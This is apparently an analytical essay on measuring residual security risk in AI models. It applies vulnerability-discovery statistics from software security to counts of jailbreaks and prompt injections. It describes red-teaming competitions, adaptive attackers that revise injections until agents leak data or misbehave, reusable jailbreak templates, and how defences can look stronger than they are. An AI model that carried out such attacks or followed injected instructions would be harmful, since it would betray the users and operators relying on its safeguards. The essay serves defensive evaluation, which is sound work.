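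Anderson considered some ways around this problem. If only 1% of the bugs mattered for security, Paddy would need about 100 helpers to find a useful one each year, but Brian's chance of having found it would still be 1%. A single repair might also remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) might do for certain memory errors. Or designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for someone to find every bug in it. Anderson thought this unlikely because it would make work harder for the application developers whom platform vendors want to attract.

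Brian does especially badly in this example because all the bugs are equally rare. If there were also 1,000 easier bugs, each taking a million hours to find, together they would turn up as often as the million hard ones. If both men searched the original version, about half of Paddy's finds would then be easy bugs, and Brian would have found nearly all the easy ones by the end of the year. His chance of having found any particular bug of Paddy's would rise from 1% to about 50%.

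Brady and colleagues' formula covers programs whose bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find. An attacker who spends s hours on a product that has already had t hours of testing and repair should find about k × s/t bugs, as long as s is much smaller than t. Finding one bug should therefore take about t/k hours, or 250 hours if k is 20 and the vendor spent 5,000 hours. Outsiders who know only the hour count have t but can't work out k without knowing what the testers found.

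### Does finding bugs use them up?

All these calculations assume that each repair leaves fewer bugs for the next person to find. Good repairs do reduce the number of bugs, but so many may remain that years of work make no visible difference. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) used NIST's public index of vulnerabilities to look for a difference. If researchers were running out of bugs to find, they should find new vulnerabilities in a given version of a program more and more slowly.

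Rescorla first examined four products: Windows NT 4.0, with 111 known vulnerabilities, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51, and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. He fitted straight lines and decay curves to the number found per quarter. None of the four showed a statistically significant decline, and the line for Windows NT sloped slightly upwards. He then grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs by the year each first appeared. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

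He pooled all the data in a way he knew would exaggerate the decline, and estimated that half of the vulnerabilities would be found in roughly two and a half years. He concluded that the true rate of discovery might well be constant. If so, publishing vulnerabilities mostly helps attackers by telling them about holes they would probably never have found.

This argument depends on people finding vulnerabilities in random order, as in Anderson's example. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that the bugs he found were often ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question of how often people rediscover the same bug needed more study. Ozment later collected data on rediscovery and used them to argue against Rescorla.

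The index did not record when programmers had introduced each vulnerability, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. People who report a vulnerability often check only recent versions, which makes old vulnerabilities look newer than they are. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) avoided this problem by using the source code history of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. For 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, they identified the version in which each had first appeared.

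Eighty-seven of the 140 vulnerabilities were already in the code when the study began. Ozment and Schechter called these foundational and used them to measure depletion, since programmers could not add to them later. Outsiders and developers reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals for the two halves, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A standard test for trends also showed a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth year.

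Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models of reliability growth, and only one fitted acceptably. By its estimates, the rate of reports fell from one per 20 days at the start of the study to one per 42 days at the end, by which time people had found about two thirds of the foundational vulnerabilities. The model is logarithmic, so the rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as Brady and colleagues would expect. If the trend continued, the rate would take about 14 more years to halve again.

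The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rescorla's data were too noisy to rule out a constant supply of vulnerabilities, but he did not show that the supply stays constant. Ozment and Schechter found that the supply shrank in OpenBSD, whose developers worked unusually hard to shrink it. Even there, people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the foundational vulnerabilities that came to light during the study. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both products, but newly written code was not reliably safer than old code. On balance, the evidence favours slow depletion in products that keep most of their code and have people who keep searching it.

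Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter knew how hard anyone had searched. A fall in reports can mean that vulnerabilities have become harder to find or that researchers have lost interest. Rescorla wrote that his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter wrote that they would have needed to know how many people examined the software, for how long and with what skill. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in the Mozilla project, which makes Firefox, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This gives some reason to suspect that changes in vulnerability counts reflect changes in effort.

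AI vendors that publish their red-teaming hours supply the information these researchers lacked. If they also published their findings for each month of testing, outsiders could see whether breaks were taking more hours to find.

### When machines do the searching

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. It is the nearest equivalent in software security to OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours, since the effort in both is machine time. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the results grow with the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total.

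The researchers simulated thousands of machines rather than running them. They recorded what the fuzzers found over time, then compressed the timeline so that one hour on two machines counted as two hours on one. This assumes that machines can share their work without loss, so finding the same bugs in the same time would take more machines than the simulation suggests.

Böhme and Falk found that adding machines finds the same bugs much sooner. In one test, a single machine needed almost six hours to make 166 fuzzing runs crash, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute. But each doubling of the number of machines added only roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so a steady supply of new ones requires exponentially more machines.

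They illustrate this with Google, which was fuzzing its own and other software on more than 25,000 machines. In their example, Google stops finding bugs, switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and repairs five more critical ones. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most about five others in a month. At that rate, an attacker with twice as many machines as Google could expect to find less than one.

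A simple formula explains the pattern. If each input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Testing finds the common bugs early, and each later tenfold increase in n adds only the next rarest group. Brady and colleagues' formula gives the same pattern, with 2.3k new bugs for every tenfold increase. If jailbreaks followed this law, OpenAI would have found only about as many new ones in its last 630,000 GPU hours as in the 63,000 before them.

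The last 630,000 hours were still useful. Under Brady and colleagues' formula, ten times as much testing and repair reduces the failure rate tenfold, because the bugs that remain are so rare. A vendor whose search finds almost nothing new may therefore have made the product much safer against anyone who searches in the same way.

However, an attacker may use a different fuzzer, which produces different inputs and could often trigger a bug that Google's tool very rarely does. In that case, the exponential growth in search effort no longer protects the vendor, and the contest looks more like the one Anderson described.

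### Doubts about measuring security at all

Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, called it quixotic to describe a system's security with a single number, because what counts as secure depends on the application. The apartment agent and the mail agent, with their identical test records, illustrate this. Yee's objection is sound, but it rules out only a universal score. A buyer can still measure how often a particular attack succeeds in the buyer's own set-up.

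Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, raised a more basic problem. A useful measure of strength would show how much effort an attacker needs. Engineers can calculate the load a steel beam will bear because small flaws usually weaken it only a little. Software is brittle, and one wrong line can compromise the entire system. Extra layers of defence may not help much if they are also buggy software. Testers could work out the least effort needed for a break only if they knew the easiest remaining flaw, and they would fix that flaw if they knew it.

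The OpenBSD results partly counter Bellovin's argument. Individual flaws are unpredictable, but the rate at which people find them can follow a regular curve, much as insurers can predict the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. This regularity is useful to anyone who cares about average losses, but much less useful to a regulator who worries about the most capable attacker, because that attacker may find a flaw that typical testers would need centuries to discover. Bellovin's argument is strongest for such attackers, and measuring the working time that skilled attackers need is an attempt to address it.

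In 2006, contributors to the Bugtraq mailing list debated what to use in place of a direct measurement of security. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, argued that a long history of bugs is little guide to how a product's security now compares with that of others. He preferred to look at who had audited the product, how extensively, and how complex the flaws they found were. His example was Sendmail, an old mail server with a notorious record, whose flaws had by then become complicated and hard to spot. Cowan (2006) replied that past performance is very often one of the best predictors available. He thought security changes only gradually, and only when something else changes, such as when developers learn about security or a new maintainer takes over.

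For AI products, Christey probably has the better approach. Cowan's argument works best when the code and the people stay the same, as they largely did in OpenBSD, where at least 61% of the lines survived unchanged for seven and a half years. AI companies, however, replace whole models within months. Christey's approach also shows the limits of hour counts, which readers can use to answer the first of his questions, how extensive the audit was, but not who did it or how hard the remaining flaws were to find.

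Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, pointed out that a successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Evidence can therefore refute a claim that a precaution is sufficient, but not a claim that it is necessary. If a vendor says that 5,000 hours of red teaming are enough to make a product secure, a single break will prove the vendor wrong. If a critic says that no product is secure with less than 10,000 hours, nothing can prove the critic wrong, since a product with fewer hours and no known breaks may have stayed unbroken only by luck. Herley warned that such requirements only accumulate, because new attacks can justify adding a precaution but no evidence can justify dropping one.

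The best reply is to make more modest claims that further testing can contradict, such as "Testers like these will find no more than one universal jailbreak per 330 hours." Researchers could also check, across many products, whether those with 5,000 hours of red teaming break less often afterwards than those with 500. If the break rates were no lower, that would be evidence that the extra hours are unnecessary, which is the kind of evidence Herley found missing. But vendors would have to publish their red-teaming hours and later breaks in a comparable form.

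### Where AI models differ from software

Much of this also applies to AI models. They accept a huge variety of inputs, some attacks are far easier to find than others, and new testers find breaks that earlier ones missed. Flaws can also persist into later versions. UK AISI's attacks transferred from o3 to ChatGPT agent, much as OpenBSD's foundational vulnerabilities persisted from one release to the next.

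The analogy is weakest for repairs. A programmer who adds a missing check to a program may change three lines and leave the rest unchanged, so earlier tests of the other parts still apply. Retraining a model changes many of its internal numbers at once, which can also change its responses to unrelated requests. Brady and colleagues' factor of 0.85 shows how much this could matter. If each repair creates r new flaws on average, the ceiling on the failure rate becomes k/((1 − r)t). With r at 0.15, as in their example, the ceiling rises by 18%. At 0.5 it doubles, so the vendor needs twice as many hours to reach the same ceiling. Once r reaches 1, there is no ceiling, and more testing and repair may not make the product safer.

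It isn't safe to assume that r is that high for AI models. Retraining can also do better than a software patch, because a model that learns to refuse one disguised request may refuse thousands of similar ones, just as Anderson's new compiler removes a whole class of bugs at once. A filter placed in front of an unchanged model is closer to an ordinary patch. Outsiders therefore need to know what kind of repair the vendor made, and whether testers then looked for new attacks or only repeated the old ones.

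Even repeating the old attacks is harder with AI models than with most software. Most programs respond the same way to the same input in the same state, so developers can check a repair by rerunning the failed test once. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. If an attack works 10% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. The tester would need 29 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 10%. Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker who submits the prompt 100 times would succeed about five times on average.

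Randomness also makes testing hours harder to interpret. In ordinary software, an hour spent on inputs that testers have already tried is mostly wasted. An AI model can respond differently to the same input, so some repetition is necessary, and 1,000 hours may cover fewer ideas than the same time spent on a conventional program. A vendor that tries every attack once will test more ideas but miss many attacks that work only occasionally.

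Software researchers can usually agree on what one bug is, because a patch identifies the faulty code. Even so, Ozment and Schechter had to make many judgements by hand. They counted closely related vulnerabilities reported within a few days of each other as one, so that a single discovery wouldn't look like several. A jailbroken model has no faulty line of code to identify. If 50 differently worded prompts all get past a safeguard, testers can't easily tell whether they have found 50 flaws or one, so two honest teams could report very different numbers for the same result.

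## What a count of attacks measures

Vendors and organisers of red-teaming contests often report how many attacks a product faced. They may mean attempts, successful attempts, distinct techniques, or scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If a tester sends an agent 1,000 versions of one trick in one scenario and 100 work, someone could honestly report 1,000 attacks, 100 or one, depending on which of these they count. These counts have very different implications for residual risk.

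### Four counts from one competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public competition that the AI security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 agents in 44 simulated scenarios for a share of $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, they had to make an AI medical clerk reveal another patient's records, and in another, get an AI hiring assistant to give their own résumé a high score.

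| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.8 million |
| Successful attempts | Over 60,000 |
| Distinct techniques | No single total, but many near-identical prompts |
| Scenarios broken | All 44, on all 22 agents |

About 3.3% of attempts in the competition succeeded, yet participants broke every agent in every scenario. The vendor of an average agent could truthfully say that the agent resisted about 97% of attacks, while a critic could be equally truthful in saying that it failed every test.

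Zou and colleagues also give success rates per user session, which depend on the denominator too. Their average over all kinds of attack is 12.7%, with 27.1% for instructions hidden in content the agent reads and 5.7% for direct chat. But a chart from the same paper, reproduced in The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, shows rates of only 1.5% to 6.7% for the individual agents. The two sets of figures must be weighted differently. Perhaps the higher average counts every scenario equally, so that scenarios people broke in a few tries matter as much as those that took thousands.

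The best-known result of the competition, that most agents break in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries, comes from a second exercise run afterward. The researchers picked up to five good successful attacks for each pairing of agent and scenario, 4,700 in all, and replayed them on 19 models. One query broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. At the competition's success rate of 3.3%, ten independent attempts would have only a 29% chance of at least one success, and 100 would have a 97% chance.

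The figure of 10 to 100 queries therefore applies to an attacker who already has a library of proven attacks, which took 1.8 million attempts to build. Someone starting from nothing would need more. However, attackers share what works, and the library also broke two models that had not been in the competition. For a product released after such a library exists, 10 to 100 queries may well be the more realistic figure.

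The number of successes also depends on the judge. One scenario forbade the agent to speak French. A participant got it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the automatic judge counted this as a successful attack. Participants could appeal when the judge wrongly rejected an attack, but nobody had a reason to appeal when it wrongly accepted one, so the total of 60,000 is probably a little too high.

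### Why repeated attacks are not independent evidence

A count of successful attacks can be much higher than the number of separate discoveries, because attackers can reuse a prompt that works. Zou and colleagues grouped the successful prompts by similarity and found clusters of almost identical prompts that had worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. One template, in which an attacker only had to swap in a new request, worked in 58% of scenarios on one of Google's models and in 33% on one of Meta's. Some of the prizes rewarded the total number of breaks, so anyone with a working template had good reason to use it everywhere.

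The results for the 22 agents were not independent either. Attacks that worked on one model tended to work on others from the same developer, and attacks that worked on the most robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of repetition. Suppose n attempts consist of groups of m variants on the same idea, and the results within a group have correlation ρ. They are then worth about

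n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. If ρ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single attempt. Unfortunately, when all the attempts fail, there is no variation from which to estimate ρ, so a vendor with a perfectly clean result can't work out from the results alone how much evidence it has.

Automated attackers can become more repetitive as they improve. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one AI model to attack another in three separate runs and rewarded it only for success. The median success rate in training rose from 4% to 40%. By the end, attacks on the same request were about 62% as varied as at the start, measured by the average distance between numerical summaries of their text. The experiment was small, with one pair of models and 26 test requests, and in two of the runs variety rose before it fell.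 But Damianakis and Psounis (2026) mention in *AutoPI* that OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-Red, which settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

A search for attacks can succeed more often and still find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests with a tool called ASPIRE that compared two ways of searching for prompt injections. The search that kept exploiting whatever had worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. In their own tests against one open model, Damianakis and Psounis got over 90% of the techniques on their list to work at least once. No rival tool got past 65%, although one had a higher success rate than theirs.

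Defences can look better than they are for the same reason. In the ASPIRE tests, three defences removed between 7% and 19% of the unique vulnerabilities. The defence that lowered the success rate most did not remove the most vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

### More successful attacks, weaker defence

Developers often retrain an agent on the attacks that succeeded against it, and one would expect more attacks to make the retraining more effective. In November 2026, researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology published a test of this. As Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, they ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. They retrained the model separately on each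 tool's successful attacks, then tested both versions against three attacks that neither had been trained on.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 385 of 560 | 187 of 560 |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, at worst | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks and collected two thirds more attacks, but the model trained on its collection was easier to hijack.

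A gap of eight tasks out of 40 is weak evidence on its own. If the two retrained models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, according to a standard exact test. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical use. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

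The researchers think this happens at least partly because once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it reuses it on task after task. Both tools had checks to enforce variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so a tool could pass them with trivial edits. The retrained model then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few attacks and may remain vulnerable to the rest.

This explains why 7,132 attacks need not be better than 4,282. It doesn't fully explain why the larger collection was worse, because by the researchers' own measure both collections soon stopped adding much that was new. Another experiment suggests that repetitive training data can do harm. Damianakis and Psounis report that when developers added attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

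The Waterloo group also built its own system, PIPETTE, which gives the attack tool an extra reward for techniques it has not used before. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained with PIPETTE. But PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the low success rate can't be attributed to the greater variety of attacks alone.

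### 47,000 attempts from six templates

A static attack uses a fixed prompt written in advance, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the prompt after seeing how the defence responds. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried both kinds on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak if at least four of five AI judges found it harmful.

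Franco's static attacks applied six fixed templates to every request, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. These attacks succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). The strongest adaptive attack, in which another AI model wrote and revised the prompts, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

The adaptive rate on Fable 5 is about 140 times the static one, which overstates the difference because a static attempt is a single prompt, while an adaptive attempt is a search that can include several. It is fairer to compare the share of requests that each method broke. Even if every static success was on a different request, the six templates together broke at most 0.2% of the requests on Fable 5 and 1.0% on Opus 4.8. The adaptive attack's share was at least 23 times as high on Fable 5 and at least eight times as high on Opus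 4.8.

Most of the adaptive successes came early. On Fable 5, just over half came at the first of three steps, when the attacking model had few if any responses to learn from. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from writing a fresh prompt for each request rather than from revising it. Either way, tens of thousands of failed static attempts are weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who can do this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern with 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero before adaptive attackers tried them.

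Franco's totals are another example of how counts can mislead. The study confirmed 1,315 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 1,282 of the later Fable 5.1, but these totals aren't comparable because Opus 4.8 faced four families of attack and Fable 5.1 only two. On those two families, the same number of attempts produced 902 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 1,282 of Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. The results also depend on how many judges must agree. On the same two families, the success rate of attacks on Fable 5 is 0.82% if all five judges are required and 4.45% if one is enough.

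Franco counted single harmful answers, so none of this contradicts Anthropic's report that its bounty produced no universal jailbreak. The study also left out the filters and monitoring of a finished product, so the rates in real use are probably lower.

### 6,000 emails to one assistant

Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and trick it into leaking a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded, and that Google suspended the assistant's email account for receiving too much email.

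Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thought the result fitted other signs that AI companies had made these attacks much harder. But he wrote that 6,000 failed attacks provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advised against any production system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

His caution seems right. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failures would put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt. But the participants averaged only three attempts each, compared with about 900 in the Gray Swan competition, and many of them probably tried the same well-known tricks. Suppose the 6,000 emails contained 100 versions each of 60 ideas, with a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes for versions of the same idea. They would then provide only as much information as about 119 independent attempts,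 and the upper bound would rise to 2.5%. In Anthropic's graphical-interface tests, attackers given 200 attempts got past Opus 4.6 more than half the time.

### Estimating what the testers missed

Repeats do help to estimate how much testers have not yet found. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest. Many species are probably still missing if many in the catch have turned up only once, and few if nearly all have turned up many times. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to software testing, treating each test input as an insect and the program's behaviour on that input as its species.

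The basic formula is the Good-Turing estimate. If n findings include f₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

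If we pick one of the n findings at random and treat it as the next to arrive, it is new compared with the other n − 1 only if its kind occurs once in the whole collection. The chance of picking such a finding is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once.

Böhme tried the estimate on a fuzzer testing an image-reading program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 447 paths through the program that were each followed by only one input. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 447/63,600,000, or seven in a million. After another 12 hours, the estimate was below one in a million. No input had crashed the program, so a first crash would also be something new, and these figures are therefore estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input causes one.

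Testers often look instead at how long ago they last found something new, but Böhme shows that this is a poor guide. At the 12-hour mark, the last new path had been found 18 minutes earlier. At the 24-hour mark, it had been found only 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become much rarer by then. Estimates based on the time since the last discovery could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within minutes. A vendor's statement that its testers found nothing new in the final week has the same weakness.

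### An invented example

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts against an agent, 100 of them succeed, and the vendor sorts the successes by technique. All the numbers here are invented.

| Successes per technique | Techniques | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 22 | 1 | 22 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 100 |

Six of the 13 techniques succeeded only once. Dividing those six by the 100 successes gives a chance of about 6% that the next successful attack uses a new technique. Most attempts fail, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new technique is much lower, at 6/10,000, or 0.06%.

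The second figure is more useful for estimating residual risk. Suppose the vendor blocks all 13 techniques completely and opens no new holes. Only unknown techniques remain, so the success rate falls from 1% to about 0.06%. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts like the testers' would still have a 45% chance of getting in. The 0.06% estimate comes from testing done before the repair, which could not be used with the rule of three to bound the rate afterward.

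*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives a related formula for how many new kinds to expect if the collection grows by a fraction t:

t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

Here f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. For 50 more successes, t is 0.5 and the formula gives about 2.4 new techniques. The formula becomes unreliable when t is greater than 1, so a vendor shouldn't use it to predict what ten times as much testing would find. The count of six is also so small that luck could easily have made it three or ten.

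### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. Böhme notes that his results hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. An attack tool that keeps repeating three tricks will soon have used each of them many times. The formula then gives a zero chance of finding a new trick, although another attacker might quickly find one. This is probably the most serious problem for AI products, because a low estimate can mean either that few techniques are left or that the testers lacked imagination.

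Tools that learn from their results also violate the assumption that findings are random draws. Böhme found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate for his fuzzer, which does learn, but he also reports a clear failure. After ten minutes the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and a related formula predicted that this would rise to 71.7% after 15 minutes. It actually rose to 83.3%, because the fuzzer had suddenly reached a new part of the program. Discovering a new family of jailbreaks could make a forecast wrong in the same way.

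The answer also depends on what counts as a different technique. Damianakis and Psounis complain that the field has no shared standard for this. They use a published scheme that divides prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. If the vendor in the example had counted only broad classes, its six one-off techniques might all have shared classes with other attacks, and the estimate would have been 0%. If it had counted every wording as a separate technique, the estimate could have been as high as 100%.

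Finally, the estimate covers only failures that somebody recognises. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of a fuzzer that triggers an attack but cannot detect that kind of attack. An AI judge that misses a subtle data leak would cause the same error in red teaming.

### What a vendor would have to publish

To calculate the estimate, outsiders need the number of attempts, the number of successes, and how many techniques succeeded once, twice, three times and so on. They also need the rules for judging a success and for telling techniques apart, preferably from a public scheme so that they can compare vendors. The figures should cover one version of the product, because a repair during testing makes some techniques look rarer than they were.

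The vendor should also explain how it collected the findings, which it can do without describing any attack. If testers could see each other's successes, some of the repeats are copies rather than independent discoveries. If the vendor paid only for the first report of each technique, testers had little reason to report repeats, and almost every technique will appear only once.

OpenAI has published some of the data needed to estimate the chance that the next attempt on GPT-5 succeeds in a new way. It reported 28,367 attempts and 277 successes on Gray Swan's platform, but the estimate also depends on how many of those successes used a technique that worked only once. If ten did, the chance is about 0.04%. If 200 did, it is about 0.7%, or 20 times higher.

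## Success rates of attackers who adapt

Sorting attacks by technique helps estimate what testers missed, but buyers also want to know how often an attacker who keeps revising an attack will succeed. Developers usually report this as an attack success rate, but they calculate it in several ways, and the results for the same test can differ by a factor of more than fifty.

### Per attempt, per scenario and within k tries

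The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed, while the rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker who makes more attempts will break more scenarios, so the rate per scenario means little without the attack budget, which here is the number of attempts the attacker had in each scenario. With a budget of k attempts, the rate per scenario is the success rate within k attempts.

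A simple formula connects the rates when all tries are alike. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The formula badly overestimates the attacker's success in one well-known test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the source of the prompt-injection figures that VentureBeat reported, describes a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and without additional safeguards. The attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan program that revises its prompt injections after seeing how the model responds. A single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, Shade should have had a better than 99% chance of success within 25 tries and been practically certain to succeed within 200, but Anthropic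 reports a 78.6% success rate at 200.

Shade succeeds on 17.8% of single tries but reaches only 78.6% after 200, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. All the 200-try results in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios when it tested later models, so 78.6% is probably 11 out of 14. If Shade never succeeds in three of the scenarios and succeeds 22.7% of the time in each of the other 11, it averages 17.8% per try but can't break more than 11 scenarios, however many tries it gets.

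If scenario i breaks with probability pᵢ per try, the share of scenarios broken within k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. This is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the average of the pᵢ. Raising one scenario's rate from 20% to 40% raises the average, but barely changes its chance of breaking within 200 tries, which was already close to 100%. A few very weak scenarios can therefore produce a high average rate per try while others remain unbroken.

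The next table makes the same comparison for other tests. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 5 are from Anthropic's system card for that model.

| Test | Rate for one try | Tries | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
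| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

The formula's estimate is roughly right for ten tries and far too high for 100 or more. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in both tests, yet Shade broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the graphical ones. In the graphical test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

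An average of 0.54% could seriously mislead a buyer. If the company treasurer's mail agent received 1,000 hostile messages a year, about five attacks would succeed at that rate. If the agent's work resembled the weak scenario, about 75 would succeed. If it resembled one of the other 13, perhaps none would, although 200 failed attacks only put the rate in such a scenario below about 1.5%.

Safeguards can also look more effective when measured by the success rate per attempt than by the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. On Opus 4.6, they cut the rate per attempt almost in half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 11 to 8. On the later Opus 4.8, they lowered the rate per attempt from 7.1% to 5.1%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8, though the extra scenario may well be due to chance.

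Attackers can also learn from their earlier tries. OpenAI compared an attacking model that made independent tries with one that received the results of its earlier tries. For the same number of tries, the model with feedback succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of tries increased. The success rate on a first try therefore understates what such an attacker can do later.

### No successes in coding

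In the coding test, Shade made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.6, and all of them failed, even when the model ran without extended thinking or additional safeguards. The results for older models in that test are all multiples of one fortieth, which suggests 40 scenarios and 8,000 attempts in each condition. By the rule of three, zero broken scenarios out of 40 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 7% across similar scenarios.

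The difference between the 0% attack success rate in coding and the 78.6% rate in the graphical interface may be due as much to the attacker as to the interface, because the two tests used different attackers. Anthropic says it worked with Gray Swan to get a stronger attacker for the graphical test because Opus 4.5 had already scored 0% in an earlier version. It mentions no such change for coding. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 0% in the graphical test too. VentureBeat nevertheless attributed the difference to moving "that same attack" from one setting to the other.

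Later coding results also suggest caution. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that Shade had broken Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with extended thinking and in 38 without it. Either Shade had improved or the newer model was weaker than Opus 4.6 in this respect, but outsiders can't tell which because the comparison doesn't include Opus 4.6.

### Twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, changed how developers test for prompt injection. Both Anthropic cards cite it as a reason not to rely on static attacks. The paper criticised people who proposed defences for usually testing them against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that had small budgets and were not adapted to the defence.

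"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences of four kinds. Three added instructions to the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four used a separate filter, and two relied on a secret kept from the attacker. The adaptive attacks proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to write a better prompt. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for static attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

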